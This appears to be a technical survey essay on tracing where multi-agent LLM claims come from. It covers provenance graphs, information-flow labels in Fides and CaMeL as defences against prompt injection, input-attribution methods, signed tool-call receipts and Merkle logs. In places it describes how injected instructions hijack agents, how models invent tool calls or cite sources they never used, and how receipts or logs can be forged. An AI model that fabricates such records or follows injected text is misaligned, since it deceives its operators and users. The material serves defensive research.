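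Context compression does the same thing within one agent, because identifiers written into the older messages can disappear along with the qualifiers. The runtime can protect the identifiers by keeping them in a separate table. It then has a record of which claims went into the summary but not of which survived, so a person or a program has to infer the links by matching the new sentences with the old ones.

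Memory updates cause errors that are harder to notice. Suppose an agent later replaces "14.2 GWh" in a memory entry with "13.1 GWh" but leaves the old source in place. The entry now cites a page that gives a different number, and any older profile that cites the entry appears to rest on the new figure. The remedy is to save each update as a new version linked to the old one. PROV calls this a revision. If the memory store doesn't keep versions, people can only infer from the contents that one entry replaced another.

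The survey suggests that memory systems are poorly prepared for this. Wang and colleagues rated seven of them, including MemGPT and Mem0, from published descriptions. All seven had at least partial mechanisms for recording how entries are written and retrieved, but none fully handled conflicts between entries or checked entries against evidence. The systems that did better on these two points were security tools that monitor a memory from outside. They track what an agent does with an entry during one session but don't preserve that history for the next. The ratings cover what the systems were designed to do, so they don't show how often identifiers go missing in use.

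### Tracing backwards and forwards

When the identifiers are intact, the graph supports two kinds of query. A backward query starts with a claim and follows the links to its sources. It leads from the finished sentence about the 14.2 GWh through the brief and the sub-agent's report to the saved page. PROV-AGENT gives the example of tracing a printing decision through the scores and the physics model to the original sensor data.

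A forward query starts with a source and finds everything that depends on it. Suppose the company discovers that one of its meters was miscalibrated and withdraws the figure. The query should find the sub-agent's report, the brief and the profile. It should also find a memory entry containing "about 14 GWh" and a sector average that another agent calculated from it. If users have already received the profile, the operator can use the results to see whom to notify.

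How much a forward query finds depends on which links it follows. Souza and colleagues follow the "used" and "generated" links to trace how a decision influenced later ones. This finds every path that the runtime logged, but it also returns unrelated claims. For example, it would return the profile's sentence about the company's founding year, because the profile as a whole used the brief. Following the "derived from" links gives a shorter list, but it misses any claim whose source the agent didn't declare. It seems sensible to use the longer list to decide what to recheck, and to let the system withdraw a claim automatically only when its derivation is well established.

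The system should keep withdrawn claims on record, because an auditor may need to know which claims the agents were relying on at the time. In PROV, invalidating an entity ends its existence. Wang and colleagues redefine invalidation so that the record remains but agents can no longer rely on it. They add that a valid withdrawal depends on authority and timing, as well as on what the two texts say. For example, a company's correction can withdraw its own earlier figure, while an anonymous blog post that gives another number only contradicts that figure.

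### Which claims survive a withdrawn source

A claim that depends on a withdrawn source may still have other support. Suppose the company owns only northern and southern sites, and the agents have also found electricity bills showing 9.0 GWh for the northern sites and 5.2 GWh for the southern sites. The claim "The company used 14.2 GWh at its owned sites in 2025" is then supported by the company's page (A) alone, and also by the northern bills (B) and the southern bills (C), but only when the two are combined.

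Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, developed a notation for this situation in databases. Each row of the original data gets a variable. When a query joins rows, the database multiplies their variables, and when it can obtain the same result in different ways, it adds them. The result is a provenance polynomial. For the energy claim, it is A + B·C. To find out whether the claim survives, replace each withdrawn source with 0 and each remaining one with 1:

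| Withdrawn | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 + 1·1 = 2 | Two lines of support |
| A | 0 + 1·1 = 1 | The claim survives on the bills |
| B | 1 + 0·1 = 1 | The claim survives on the page |
| A and B | 0 + 0·1 = 0 | The claim has lost its support |

A claim's polynomial also carries over to claims derived from it. Suppose an agent divides the 14.2 GWh by a headcount of 2,000 from a staff report (D) and gets 7.1 MWh per employee. The new claim has the polynomial (A + B·C)·D, or A·D + B·C·D. It still has support without the page, but not without the staff report, which appears in both terms.

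The answer depends on choosing the right variables. If the page and both sets of bills take their numbers from a single metering system M, then M should replace all three variables. The polynomial becomes M + M·M, which is 0 when M is withdrawn because both apparent lines of support depend on it.

A database can write the polynomial itself because it tracks exactly how it combined its rows, but a log of an agent's run shows only that A, B and C were all in the prompt. If the system assumed that the claim needed all three (A·B·C), it would drop the claim whenever any one of them was withdrawn. If it assumed that each was enough alone (A + B + C), it would keep the claim even when only the northern bills remained, and those show only 9.0 GWh. Someone has to judge which sources support the claim together and which support it separately.

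Artificial intelligence researchers worked on the same problem long before language models. In *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), Jon Doyle described a program that stores the reasons for each belief. A belief stays in force as long as at least one of its reasons holds. When a premise is withdrawn, the program rechecks every belief that depended on it. Two beliefs that support only each other do not count as supported. A reason can also depend on the absence of a belief, as in "accept the company's figure unless there is a correction". The basic polynomials cannot express this kind of exception because they cover only queries that combine data without checking whether something is missing.

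Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a program that labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. For the energy claim, these sets are {A} and {B, C}, which correspond to the two terms of the polynomial. When A is withdrawn, the program crosses out every set that contains A and keeps the beliefs that still have a set left. It also records which assumptions contradict each other, so it can work out what would follow from each of two conflicting sources. The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions, so an agent that reads hundreds of pages would probably have to keep such labels only for its important claims.

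Both systems were built for programs with explicit reasoning steps. Because a language model's steps aren't explicit, an agent's truth maintenance would depend on links that someone inferred or declared. A claim can also lose its support and still be true. After the page and the northern bills are withdrawn, the company may still have used 14.2 GWh, but the agents no longer have a good reason to say so.

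### What the survey found missing

Wang and colleagues found no benchmark for complete chains and a lack of reported protection against tampering in the 71 works they examined. They also found that few systems combine detailed provenance with several of its uses, such as checking claims, finding errors and blocking unsafe actions.

The survey's conclusion about benchmarks has the most evidence behind it. The survey sorts its catalogue of 25 entries into six families and rates them on seven capabilities, including evidence labels, tool calls and memory. Although each family receives the highest rating that any of its members earned, none got the top rating for provenance relations or for recovery, which means using provenance to repair a run after something has gone wrong. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether an entry can be traced to its source. Wang and colleagues argue that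 researchers would need to publish runs that others can replay, with the correct links marked, and that more tasks of the current kind would not help.

The other two conclusions are weaker. The survey's table of systems lists only each system's main purpose, so Wang and colleagues claim only that few systems combine several uses. The conclusion about tampering is based on published descriptions, which may leave out protections that a system has.

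The survey curated its works from seed papers and had no second independent coder, which limits all three conclusions. The preprints it covers are concentrated in areas such as monitoring and runtime enforcement, where Wang and colleagues see the sharpest gaps, so they advise more caution about those areas.

A benchmark for complete chains would also need a way to score them, and the survey found no agreed measure. Scoring completeness requires a second, exhaustive log to show what the first one missed. Checking for contradictions in time is easier, since a program can count how often an agent used an entry after its withdrawal. Accuracy is the hardest to define, because careful annotators can draw different graphs of the same run. For example, they may disagree about whether to include a passage that the agent read but didn't need. One option Wang and colleagues suggest is to score each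 link separately and give less weight to links on which the annotators disagree.

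## Finding which inputs shaped a model's output

Suppose the search sub-agent reads forty web pages before it reports the 14.2 GWh figure. The log lists all forty, but it doesn't show whether the figure came from the company's page, another page that repeats it, or the model's training.

Three methods can narrow the list of inputs that may have shaped an output. The runtime can label every input and pass the labels on to whatever the model writes, which gives a recorded link. An auditor can remove an input and see whether the output changes, which gives an inferred link. The agent can also name its own sources, which gives a declared link.

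### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a computer security technique that labels each piece of data and updates the labels whenever a program combines data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called Fides. The system is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or email that the agent reads. The labels also show where a claim could have come from.

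Under the basic rule, an output gets the "join" (⊔) of its inputs' labels. If the only labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), then T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. Labels can also be sets of people. For sets of possible writers, the join is the union. If Ann, Bob and Carol could write to one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan to another, then any of the four could have contributed to a summary of both. For sets of permitted readers, the join is the intersection, so if the same groups were the readers, only Bob and Carol could read the summary. For tracing claims, the natural label is a set of source identifiers, joined by union as sets of writers are.

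Under this rule, the combined label covers every source in the context that could have contributed to the output, even one that the model paraphrased beyond recognition. This is because a model can draw only on its training and its context window, and the runtime has a record of everything it put in that window. The label doesn't cover anything the model learned in training.

A source can also affect a claim by determining which step the agent takes next. Suppose an agent plans to open the sustainability report if a forum post mentions one, and the company's page otherwise. The post then determines which figure the agent reports, although none of its text reaches the claim. The formal guarantee for Fides doesn't cover such indirect flows, because Costa and colleagues consider covering them too restrictive for practical use. *SPA* (2026) describes a stricter rule for agents that write their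 plan in advance, under which every step inside a branch also takes the label of the data that the branch depended on.

The basic rule can't exclude any page the model has read. Suppose thirty-nine of the forty pages are audited reports and one is an anonymous forum post. Once the post enters the context, every later claim counts as untrusted, including those the model copied from the audited reports. Listing each claim's sources doesn't help, because every list would include all forty pages. If a lead agent combined five agents' reports, each based on a different set of forty pages, every sentence in its brief would have two hundred possible sources.

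*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and treats the precise propagation of labels through language models as an open problem. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how it depends on a system's design. The number of agents and how developers distribute tools among them made a large difference, and some structural features had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the loss of usefulness. No design they tried prevented the loss entirely, so they conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels.

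### How Fides and CaMeL limit the spread

Fides keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses the next step. When a tool result would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive, the runtime stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also send the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model's answer goes into a new variable. If the planner opens a variable, the planner's context takes on that variable's label.

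Fides can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. A policy may let the agent act on that answer even if it comes from an untrusted page, because a single bit is too short to contain hidden instructions.

This design also gives claims narrower labels. If the quarantined model extracts the electricity figure from one page at a time, the figure from the company's page gets the labels of that page and the planner's context, but not those of the other thirty-nine pages. A claim that compares several pages still needs the labels of all of them.

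Costa and colleagues measured the effect on task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked it, averaged over the four environments.

| Planner | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, with all tool results in its context | 84% | 42% |
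| Fides | 61% | 50% |

With the checks on, the basic planner completed only half as many tasks, because one untrusted result can block most later actions. Fides lost less when the checks were switched on, but its completion rate without them was 23.7 percentage points lower than the basic planner's because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, that gap shrank to 6.3 points. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic planner without the checks, and none against any planner with them.

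Debenedetti and colleagues published a stricter design, CaMeL, in 2025. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A second model extracts information from untrusted text but cannot send instructions back to the first. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

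The planner writes the program before any data arrives, so it needs the format of each tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that the system needed full descriptions of these formats to reach reasonable performance, and describes providing them as a modest, one-time job. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns of CaMeL in which the policy checks blocked every attack but severely reduced the number of tasks completed. With the checks off, one plan became a loop that carried out any instructions in a file, which exposed the system to attack again.

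Earlier papers reported that such systems complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair because one agent may never break a policy while the other has no restrictions. In practice, an agent without labels has to ask a person before every action with consequences. Under that rule, an ordinary agent running o3-mini completed 24.3% of the tasks without asking anyone, while Fides completed 50.1%. A new version that tells the planner about the labels and policies reached 59.1%. Several of the researchers also built Fides, so the team is again testing its own design.

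A system can also narrow labels after the model has replied. Costa and colleagues describe an approach by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which parts of the context influenced a reply, then has the model rewrite the reply from those parts alone. The new reply needs only the labels of those parts. However, the selection still depended on the full context, so a discarded part could have affected which parts were kept.

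### Removing an input and running the model again

The direct way to test whether an input influenced a claim is to delete the input, run the model again and measure how the claim's probability changes. Deleting inputs one at a time is called "leave-one-out". This method can underestimate a source's influence when another source contains the same fact, because the model can still get the fact from the remaining source.

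Suppose pages A and B both give the company's electricity use as 14.2 GWh. The model's probability of writing that figure depends on which pages are in its context:

| Pages in the context | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Removing A lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so A's leave-one-out score is 0.01, and B's is the same. The two scores add up to 0.02, although the pages together raised the probability by 0.85.

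Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoid this problem. They average what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. If A is added first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94, a gain of 0.84. If A is added after B, the gain is 0.01. A's Shapley value is the average, (0.84 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.425, and B's is the same. The two values add up to the full gain of 0.85.

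The two methods suit different questions. If the company withdraws page A and an operator wants to know whether the agent would still make the claim, leave-one-out correctly shows that almost nothing would change. If an auditor wants to know where the claim came from, the leave-one-out score of 0.01 is misleading and the Shapley value of 0.425 is more useful. But a Shapley value is a share of the credit, so it doesn't predict what removing one page would do. It also depends on how many copies of the page there are. If a third identical page left the total at 0.95, each page's share would fall to 0.85 / 3, or about 0.28, even though page A had not changed.

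Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of sources, which for forty pages means 2⁴⁰, or more than a trillion. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gets a rough answer with far less computation. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context and measures how probable the original statement remains after each deletion. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences were present. The fitting procedure favours formulas that give most sentences a weight of zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few. In one example, 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

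Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 deletions, it matched or beat leave-one-out, scores based on the models' attention weights, and scores based on similarity of meaning. When they planted a prompt injection in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The results date from 2024, and both models are much less capable than those that run agents today.

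A linear formula assumes that the effects of the sentences add up, which they don't when one page repeats another. When fitted to all four rows of the table, the formula correctly gives A and B equal weight, but it predicts a probability of about 0.83 when one page is missing, instead of the true 0.94.

ContextCite can also understate a source's influence in longer replies, because it keeps the earlier part of the reply in place when it scores a sentence. If the first sentence gives the 14.2 GWh and the third repeats it, the model can copy the figure from the first, so deleting the page may barely affect the third. An auditor should therefore test the sentence where the figure first appears. The method also needs the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Without them, an auditor would have to run the model many times and count how often the claim appears.

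Testing an input's influence is harder with an agent than with a single reply, because removing the input can change what the agent does next. If the auditor removes the company's page, the sub-agent may open the sustainability report instead. The auditor then has to either let the agent take this new path, which tests whether the whole run depended on the page, or keep the later steps as they were, which tests only whether one model call did.

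### Auditing an agent's whole run

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that searches a finished run for paths from untrusted inputs to sensitive tool calls, such as sending an email or writing a report. It also saves labels with memory entries, because otherwise the labels would disappear when the session ends and the agent would later retrieve the text without them.

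NeuroTaint first compares the content of the tool call with the sources. It looks for a unique marker it planted in the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole source and in short pieces of it. If nothing matches, it checks whether a source affected the decision without leaving any text behind. A judge model receives the agent's history and a version in which a neutral placeholder replaces the source, then estimates whether the agent would still have made the call.

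The judge's answer is a prediction, which is weaker evidence than a second run, and the judge assigns its own confidence score. NeuroTaint also replaces only one source at a time. If either of two pages alone would have led the agent to make the same call, even a perfect judge would predict both times that the agent would have made it anyway. The audit would then miss both pages, just as leave-one-out almost does in the example above.

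Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. It found 187 of the 200 paths and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for their version of Fides. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per step, and each question to the judge took 457 tokens.

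The comparison favours NeuroTaint because Fides was designed to block risky actions and treats any path from a source to a tool call as suspicious. On two older benchmarks for detecting unsafe actions, the systems scored almost the same. Most of the missed paths involved text that agents had paraphrased repeatedly or stored and retrieved later, as happens to claims passed between agents. Most of the false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with a source or that the model could have produced from its training. Similar wording is evidence that one text derives from another, but it can't show that the model needed the source.

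### Citations and stated reasoning

Asking the agent for its sources is the easiest method. But a model can write "14.2 GWh" from its training and then cite the company's page because it contains the same number. When a separate agent adds citations to a finished report, as in Anthropic's research system, the citations can't be a record of what the writing agent used, though they may still lead the reader to a page that supports the claim.

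Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why the difference between support and influence matters when a model is wrong. If a model misreads the figure for owned sites as a company-wide total, a search for support may find nothing, while a removal test would identify the misread passage. Measuring influence can also help with checking support. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when given only the sentences that had most influenced them than when given the whole context.

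An auditor can check whether a model used a page it cited by removing the fact from the model's input, but has to remove every copy. In the two-page example, deleting only page A would wrongly suggest that the model hadn't used A, because it could still read the figure on page B. Changing the passage can reveal more than deleting it. If the auditor replaces 14.2 with 17.6 on both pages and the model writes 17.6, the figure came from the pages. If the model still writes 14.2, it got the figure elsewhere, even if it cites one of them.

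The same caution applies to a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. Reasoning that the model writes before the answer is in its context when it answers, so it can influence the answer, but it may not accurately describe what else did. An explanation that the model writes afterwards can't have influenced the answer. Wang and colleagues extend this caution to statements about responsibility. Saying that a particular sub-agent caused an error implies that the outcome would otherwise have been different, and establishing this requires a replay or a careful reviewer.

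### What each method can certify

| Method | What it can certify about a link | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Label propagation | No text from a source outside the label reached the claim through the context | The runtime labels every input and keeps the labels in memory |
| Removal and replay | The claim became less likely, by a measured amount, when the input was missing | The same model and prompt, and no other copy of the fact |
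| A judge model's prediction | A second model expected the action to change | The judge predicts the agent's behaviour well |
| Citation or stated reasoning | The agent named this source | The record preserves what the agent wrote |

Labels are most useful for ruling sources out. When a company withdraws a page, an operator can skip every claim whose label doesn't list that page, provided the labels also account for the page's effect on which steps the agent took. Removal tests take too much compute to run on every claim, so it makes sense to save them for the most important remaining claims.

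For an important claim, changing how the agent writes it may be easier than analysing it afterwards. The runtime can give a fresh model only the question and the company's page, and have it write the sentence about electricity. The label then contains only that page, and no second copy can distort a removal test. Running the model again without the page shows whether it would have given the figure anyway.

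## Proving that a tool call returned what the agent says

A log is useful for tracing only if it shows what each tool returned. But a model can write "according to the company's website" when the runtime never fetched the page, and an operator can edit the log after a customer complains. A checker therefore needs a call record that the model could not have written and, ideally, that the operator could not have changed.

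### A receipt for each tool call

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a runtime called NabaOS that writes a receipt for every tool call. The runtime carries out the call, hashes the input and the output, and signs the record. For the fetch of the energy company's page, the receipt might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this receipt |
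| Tool name | "web_fetch" |
| Input hash | The SHA-256 hash of the request, including the page's address |
| Output hash | The SHA-256 hash of the raw output |
| Result count | 1 |
| Facts | Values extracted from the output, such as "electricity 2025: 14.2 GWh" |
| Time and duration | When the call took place and how many milliseconds it took |
| Signature | An HMAC made with the runtime's secret key |

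The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the full receipt, so it can cite a receipt but can't create a valid one. If it cites an identifier that isn't in the runtime's ledger, the call never happened.

The formula Basu prints for the signature covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. It leaves out the result count, though he writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone with access to the stored receipts could also change "14.2" to "17.6" in the facts field, and the signature would still match. A developer who copies the design should sign every field.

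To check an answer, the runtime first asks the model to label each factual claim by type and cite a receipt for it. A program then handles each type differently:

- For a claim taken directly from a tool's output, it finds the receipt, checks the signature and compares the claim with the count and the facts.
- For an inference, it checks that the premises appear in the facts.
- For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks that the count is zero.
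- For a claim credited to an outside source, it checks that the runtime fetched that source.
- It flags everything else as ungrounded.

Between 85% and 92% of responses included the labels, depending on the model. The program treats an answer without labels as ungrounded throughout.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages. Two thirds of them contained a deliberately inserted error, and the rest were clean. The system added about 12 milliseconds per response and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. It caught these shares of the errors:

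| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The six types were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of these rates, 87%, but Basu reports 91%. The system also missed some invented tool calls, which is odd because he calls that check deterministic. The best of the alternatives he tried, a small classifier, caught 68%. These are one author's results for his own design, and he acknowledges that real errors may be subtler than scripted ones.

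Each tool's developer decides which values go into the facts field, so a receipt can omit an important qualifier. In the energy-use example, if the web tool extracts "14.2 GWh" but leaves out "owned sites", the sentence "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025" matches the receipt even though the figure covers only owned sites.

### Who can check a receipt

Basu's receipts are HMACs, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. The runtime can use them to detect when its own model invents a call, but they prove nothing to a customer who distrusts the operator.

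Outsiders can check a public-key signature, but an operator who holds the private key can still sign a false record. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts from AI providers because the signer is the party under suspicion. A signer may also try to withdraw or replace a receipt later, but an append-only log makes this hard to hide.

### How a Merkle log exposes changes

A Merkle log combines the hashes of all its records into a single hash, called the root. Suppose the log contains eight receipts, R1 to R8. The program builds the root in four steps:

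1. It hashes each receipt to get H1 to H8.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. H1 and H2 give H12, H3 and H4 give H34, and so on up to H78.
3. It does the same with these four hashes, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. It hashes those two together to get the root, which the log's operator publishes.

An owner can confirm that R3 is in the log without seeing the other seven receipts. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The owner hashes R3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this matches the published root, R3 is in the log exactly as the owner has it. Changing one character of R3 would change H3, H34, H1234 and the root.

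Each additional hash in an inclusion proof doubles the number of receipts the log can hold. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 receipts, and 20 are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. A proof for a log of a million receipts therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The owner can also check that the operator has only added to the log. If the operator adds four receipts to the original eight, the new root is the hash of the old root and the combined hash of the new receipts. An owner who kept the old root needs only the combined hash of the new receipts to confirm that the first eight are unchanged.

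A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing one root to the owner and another to an auditor. Independent witnesses make this harder by checking that each new root extends the previous one before they sign it. If the owner accepts only roots signed by several witnesses, the operator can't present a different history without the witnesses' help.

An inclusion proof does not show that the owner has received every relevant receipt. In an example from *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), an operator returns only ten of the twenty matching receipts in the log, and all ten pass every check. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by having each receipt sent to several logs and querying them all.

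### Operator, separate recorder or called service

| Who holds the signing key | Example | Who could sign a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | NabaOS | The operator, or an attacker who takes over the runtime |
| A separate recorder | Epistemic Guard | Whoever runs the recorder |
| The service that received the call | Sello | The service |

The second design protects against a hijacked agent. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) places a separate program between the agent and its MCP servers. This program holds the signing key, signs a receipt for each call with a public-key signature, and adds the receipt to a Merkle log. It also records whether the call succeeded, failed, was refused before it ran, or crashed. In a test with ten calls of each kind, it classified all 40 correctly. The record is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, such as direct access to a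 command line.

The operator usually owns the machine that runs the recorder, so a customer gains little from the recorder unless an outside company runs it. According to Figuera, the makers of Pipelock, a similar product, have planned a version with an independent signer but have not released it.

In Figuera's own protocol, Sello, the service that the agent calls holds the signing key. The agent presents an access token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log with witnesses. The owner later uses the token to find the receipts in the log. Someone who steals a service's key can put a false date in a receipt, so Sello uses the time the log accepted it.

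On a laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, excluding the network delay of sending it to a real log. The larger obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero because services have no reason to issue receipts. An agent that calls only services without Sello generates no receipts, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign whatever the two agree on.

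Figuera also compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none includes a signature from the called service. But he describes one of them, Signet, as letting an MCP server sign its responses with its own key, so the idea isn't unique to Sello. His stronger claim is that no other system combines such a signature with encryption to the owner, a public log and a way for the owner to find the receipts.

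### Proofs that data came from a particular website

The energy company is unlikely to install Sello to help strangers' agents. A second group of methods works with ordinary websites and requires no changes to them.

Agents connect to most websites through TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. The site's certificate lets the agent check that it has reached the right server, but the server doesn't sign the page. The agent and the server share the keys that protect the page in transit, so the agent could alter its copy and produce matching integrity codes. An outsider therefore can't rely on the agent's recording of the session, for the same reason that an HMAC receipt doesn't convince a customer.

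TLSNotary solves this by adding a notary, a third party that holds part of the agent's session key. The agent can't decrypt or forge messages alone until it has committed to a fixed record of the session. The notary then signs that commitment without having seen the page. The agent can later reveal just the line about the 14.2 GWh and prove that it was in the response. The checker must trust that the notary and the agent's operator did not collude.

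According to *Binding Agent ID* (2025), a verifier should confirm that the certificate leads back to a trusted authority and names the right site, that the response passes TLS's integrity test, and that the response has the same hash the agent published. In an alternative that *TrustedARI* (2026) calls "proxy mode", an intermediary relays the encrypted traffic and checks it without reading the content.

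*VET Your Agent* (2025) tested notary proofs on agents. A session of 32 rounds took 136 seconds (about four seconds per round) with an ordinary software notary, and 152 seconds with a notary running inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't easily tamper with. One of the test agents traded on market data, and the proofs covered the decisions it received from Claude Haiku 4.5. The method can therefore show that a model provider's server sent a particular answer, but not which model the provider ran to produce it.

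### Proofs that a model produced an output

A provider might secretly use a smaller model than it advertises. To prove that it didn't, the provider can publish a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then proves that those weights produced the output from the given input. A proof that also hides the weights and any private input is a zero-knowledge proof.

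*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover first rewrites the whole computation as equations over integers modulo a prime. The verifier then checks each enormous sum in a few short rounds of random challenges, which would almost certainly catch a cheating prover. For steps that are awkward to write as arithmetic, the prover shows that every input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. Proving takes much more computation than checking because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the model.

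The time required has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cited 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters and called the approach impractical. The next table combines figures from Xia and colleagues, Solberg (2026) in *Sable*, and *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a different way of checking a server's work.

| System | Model | What it proved | Time on one data-centre or workstation GPU |
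|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | One next token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

The three systems differ in hardware and security settings, and they don't prove the same thing, so they can't be ranked by time. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. It is faster in batches, at about 111 tokens per second, or some nine seconds per 1,024-token window. Sable covers the whole reply but is not zero-knowledge, and each proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB. According to Solberg, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of that length. That is still too slow for every step of an agent's work, but cheap enough for a disputed answer.

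Much of the difference in proving speed comes from specialised hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 model took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a whole run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to prove the run with zkLLM, but gives up the purely cryptographic guarantee.

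FlashProve and Sable also produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic. Sable's version agreed with the original model on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version for the proof to cover what customers receive. Song's alternative checks random samples of the ordinary computation. At its default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass.

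For the energy profile, such a proof would show that a particular model received the line "Electricity use, 2025: 14.2 GWh" and wrote "The company used 14.2 GWh of electricity in 2025". The model did this, so the proof would be valid even though the sentence is wrong. Basu makes the same objection, that a model can correctly compute a false statement.

### Tying a claim to a passage

A checker who has the receipt for the web page must still find the passage a claim is based on. Even if the citation names the right passage and the log is intact, an operator could have taken the citation from one run and attached it to a sentence from another.

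Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, prevent this by hashing the pieces together. Each of their receipts records:

- the claim and the exact characters it occupies in the agent's answer;
- the source passage, with its position, its hash and a quotation;
- the version of the source and whether the agent had access to it;
- a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to the answer.

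A final hash covers all of these. The verifier extracts the claim from the stored answer and the passage from the stored source, recalculates the hashes, and rejects the receipt if anything differs.

The verifier caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap a part of one receipt for a part of another. When the swapped part was the claim, a citation with a separate log caught 18% of the attempts. Giving the two a shared run number raised this to 23%, and the joint hash raised it to 99%.

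In a second test, the team damaged each of 16 valid receipts in nine ways, for example by shifting the passage's position or reordering the log. The verifier rejected all 144 damaged receipts. The team also attached a misleading claim that shared words with the source to each of the 16 valid receipts, and the system accepted every one. Its basic rule for support requires only that half of the claim's distinct words appear in the passage.

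The lead agent's brief would pass this rule too. "Electricity use, 2025: 14.2 GWh" counts as five words, because the rule splits "14.2" at the decimal point and drops the single-digit "2". Three of the five, "2025", "14" and "GWh", appear in "14.2 GWh at owned sites in 2025". Hu and colleagues expected such failures and report support separately from integrity. On 384 claim-passage pairs labelled by people, a stricter rule accepted 7% of unsupported claims, down from 32%.

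The receipt also depends on the runtime recording the page accurately. If the runtime stored a false copy, every hash would still match it. A signature from the website or a notary's proof could make the false copy detectable.

### Refusing to sign what the model says

Receipts lose their value if a model's own statements can get the same signature as a tool's output. Epistemic Guard sorts information into seven classes, including statements from the user, verified tool results and model prose. Five classes have a signing key. The other two, model prose and untrusted text from tools, have none, so the software cannot sign them. The agent's memory database rejects any entry without a valid signature. In Maxwell's test, it blocked all 50 entries of model prose and all 50 with forged keys, and accepted all 200 legitimate ones.

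The rule would stop the lead agent from saving "about average for the sector" as a verified tool result, but it depends on claims being sorted correctly. Inferences are one of the classes that can be signed, so a program that classified the remark as an inference would presumably let it into memory.

Epistemic Guard also compares the agent's reply with the receipts before the user sees it. It flags any claim to have done something, such as "I've updated the file", if no successful call matches. It does not check factual statements like the energy figure.

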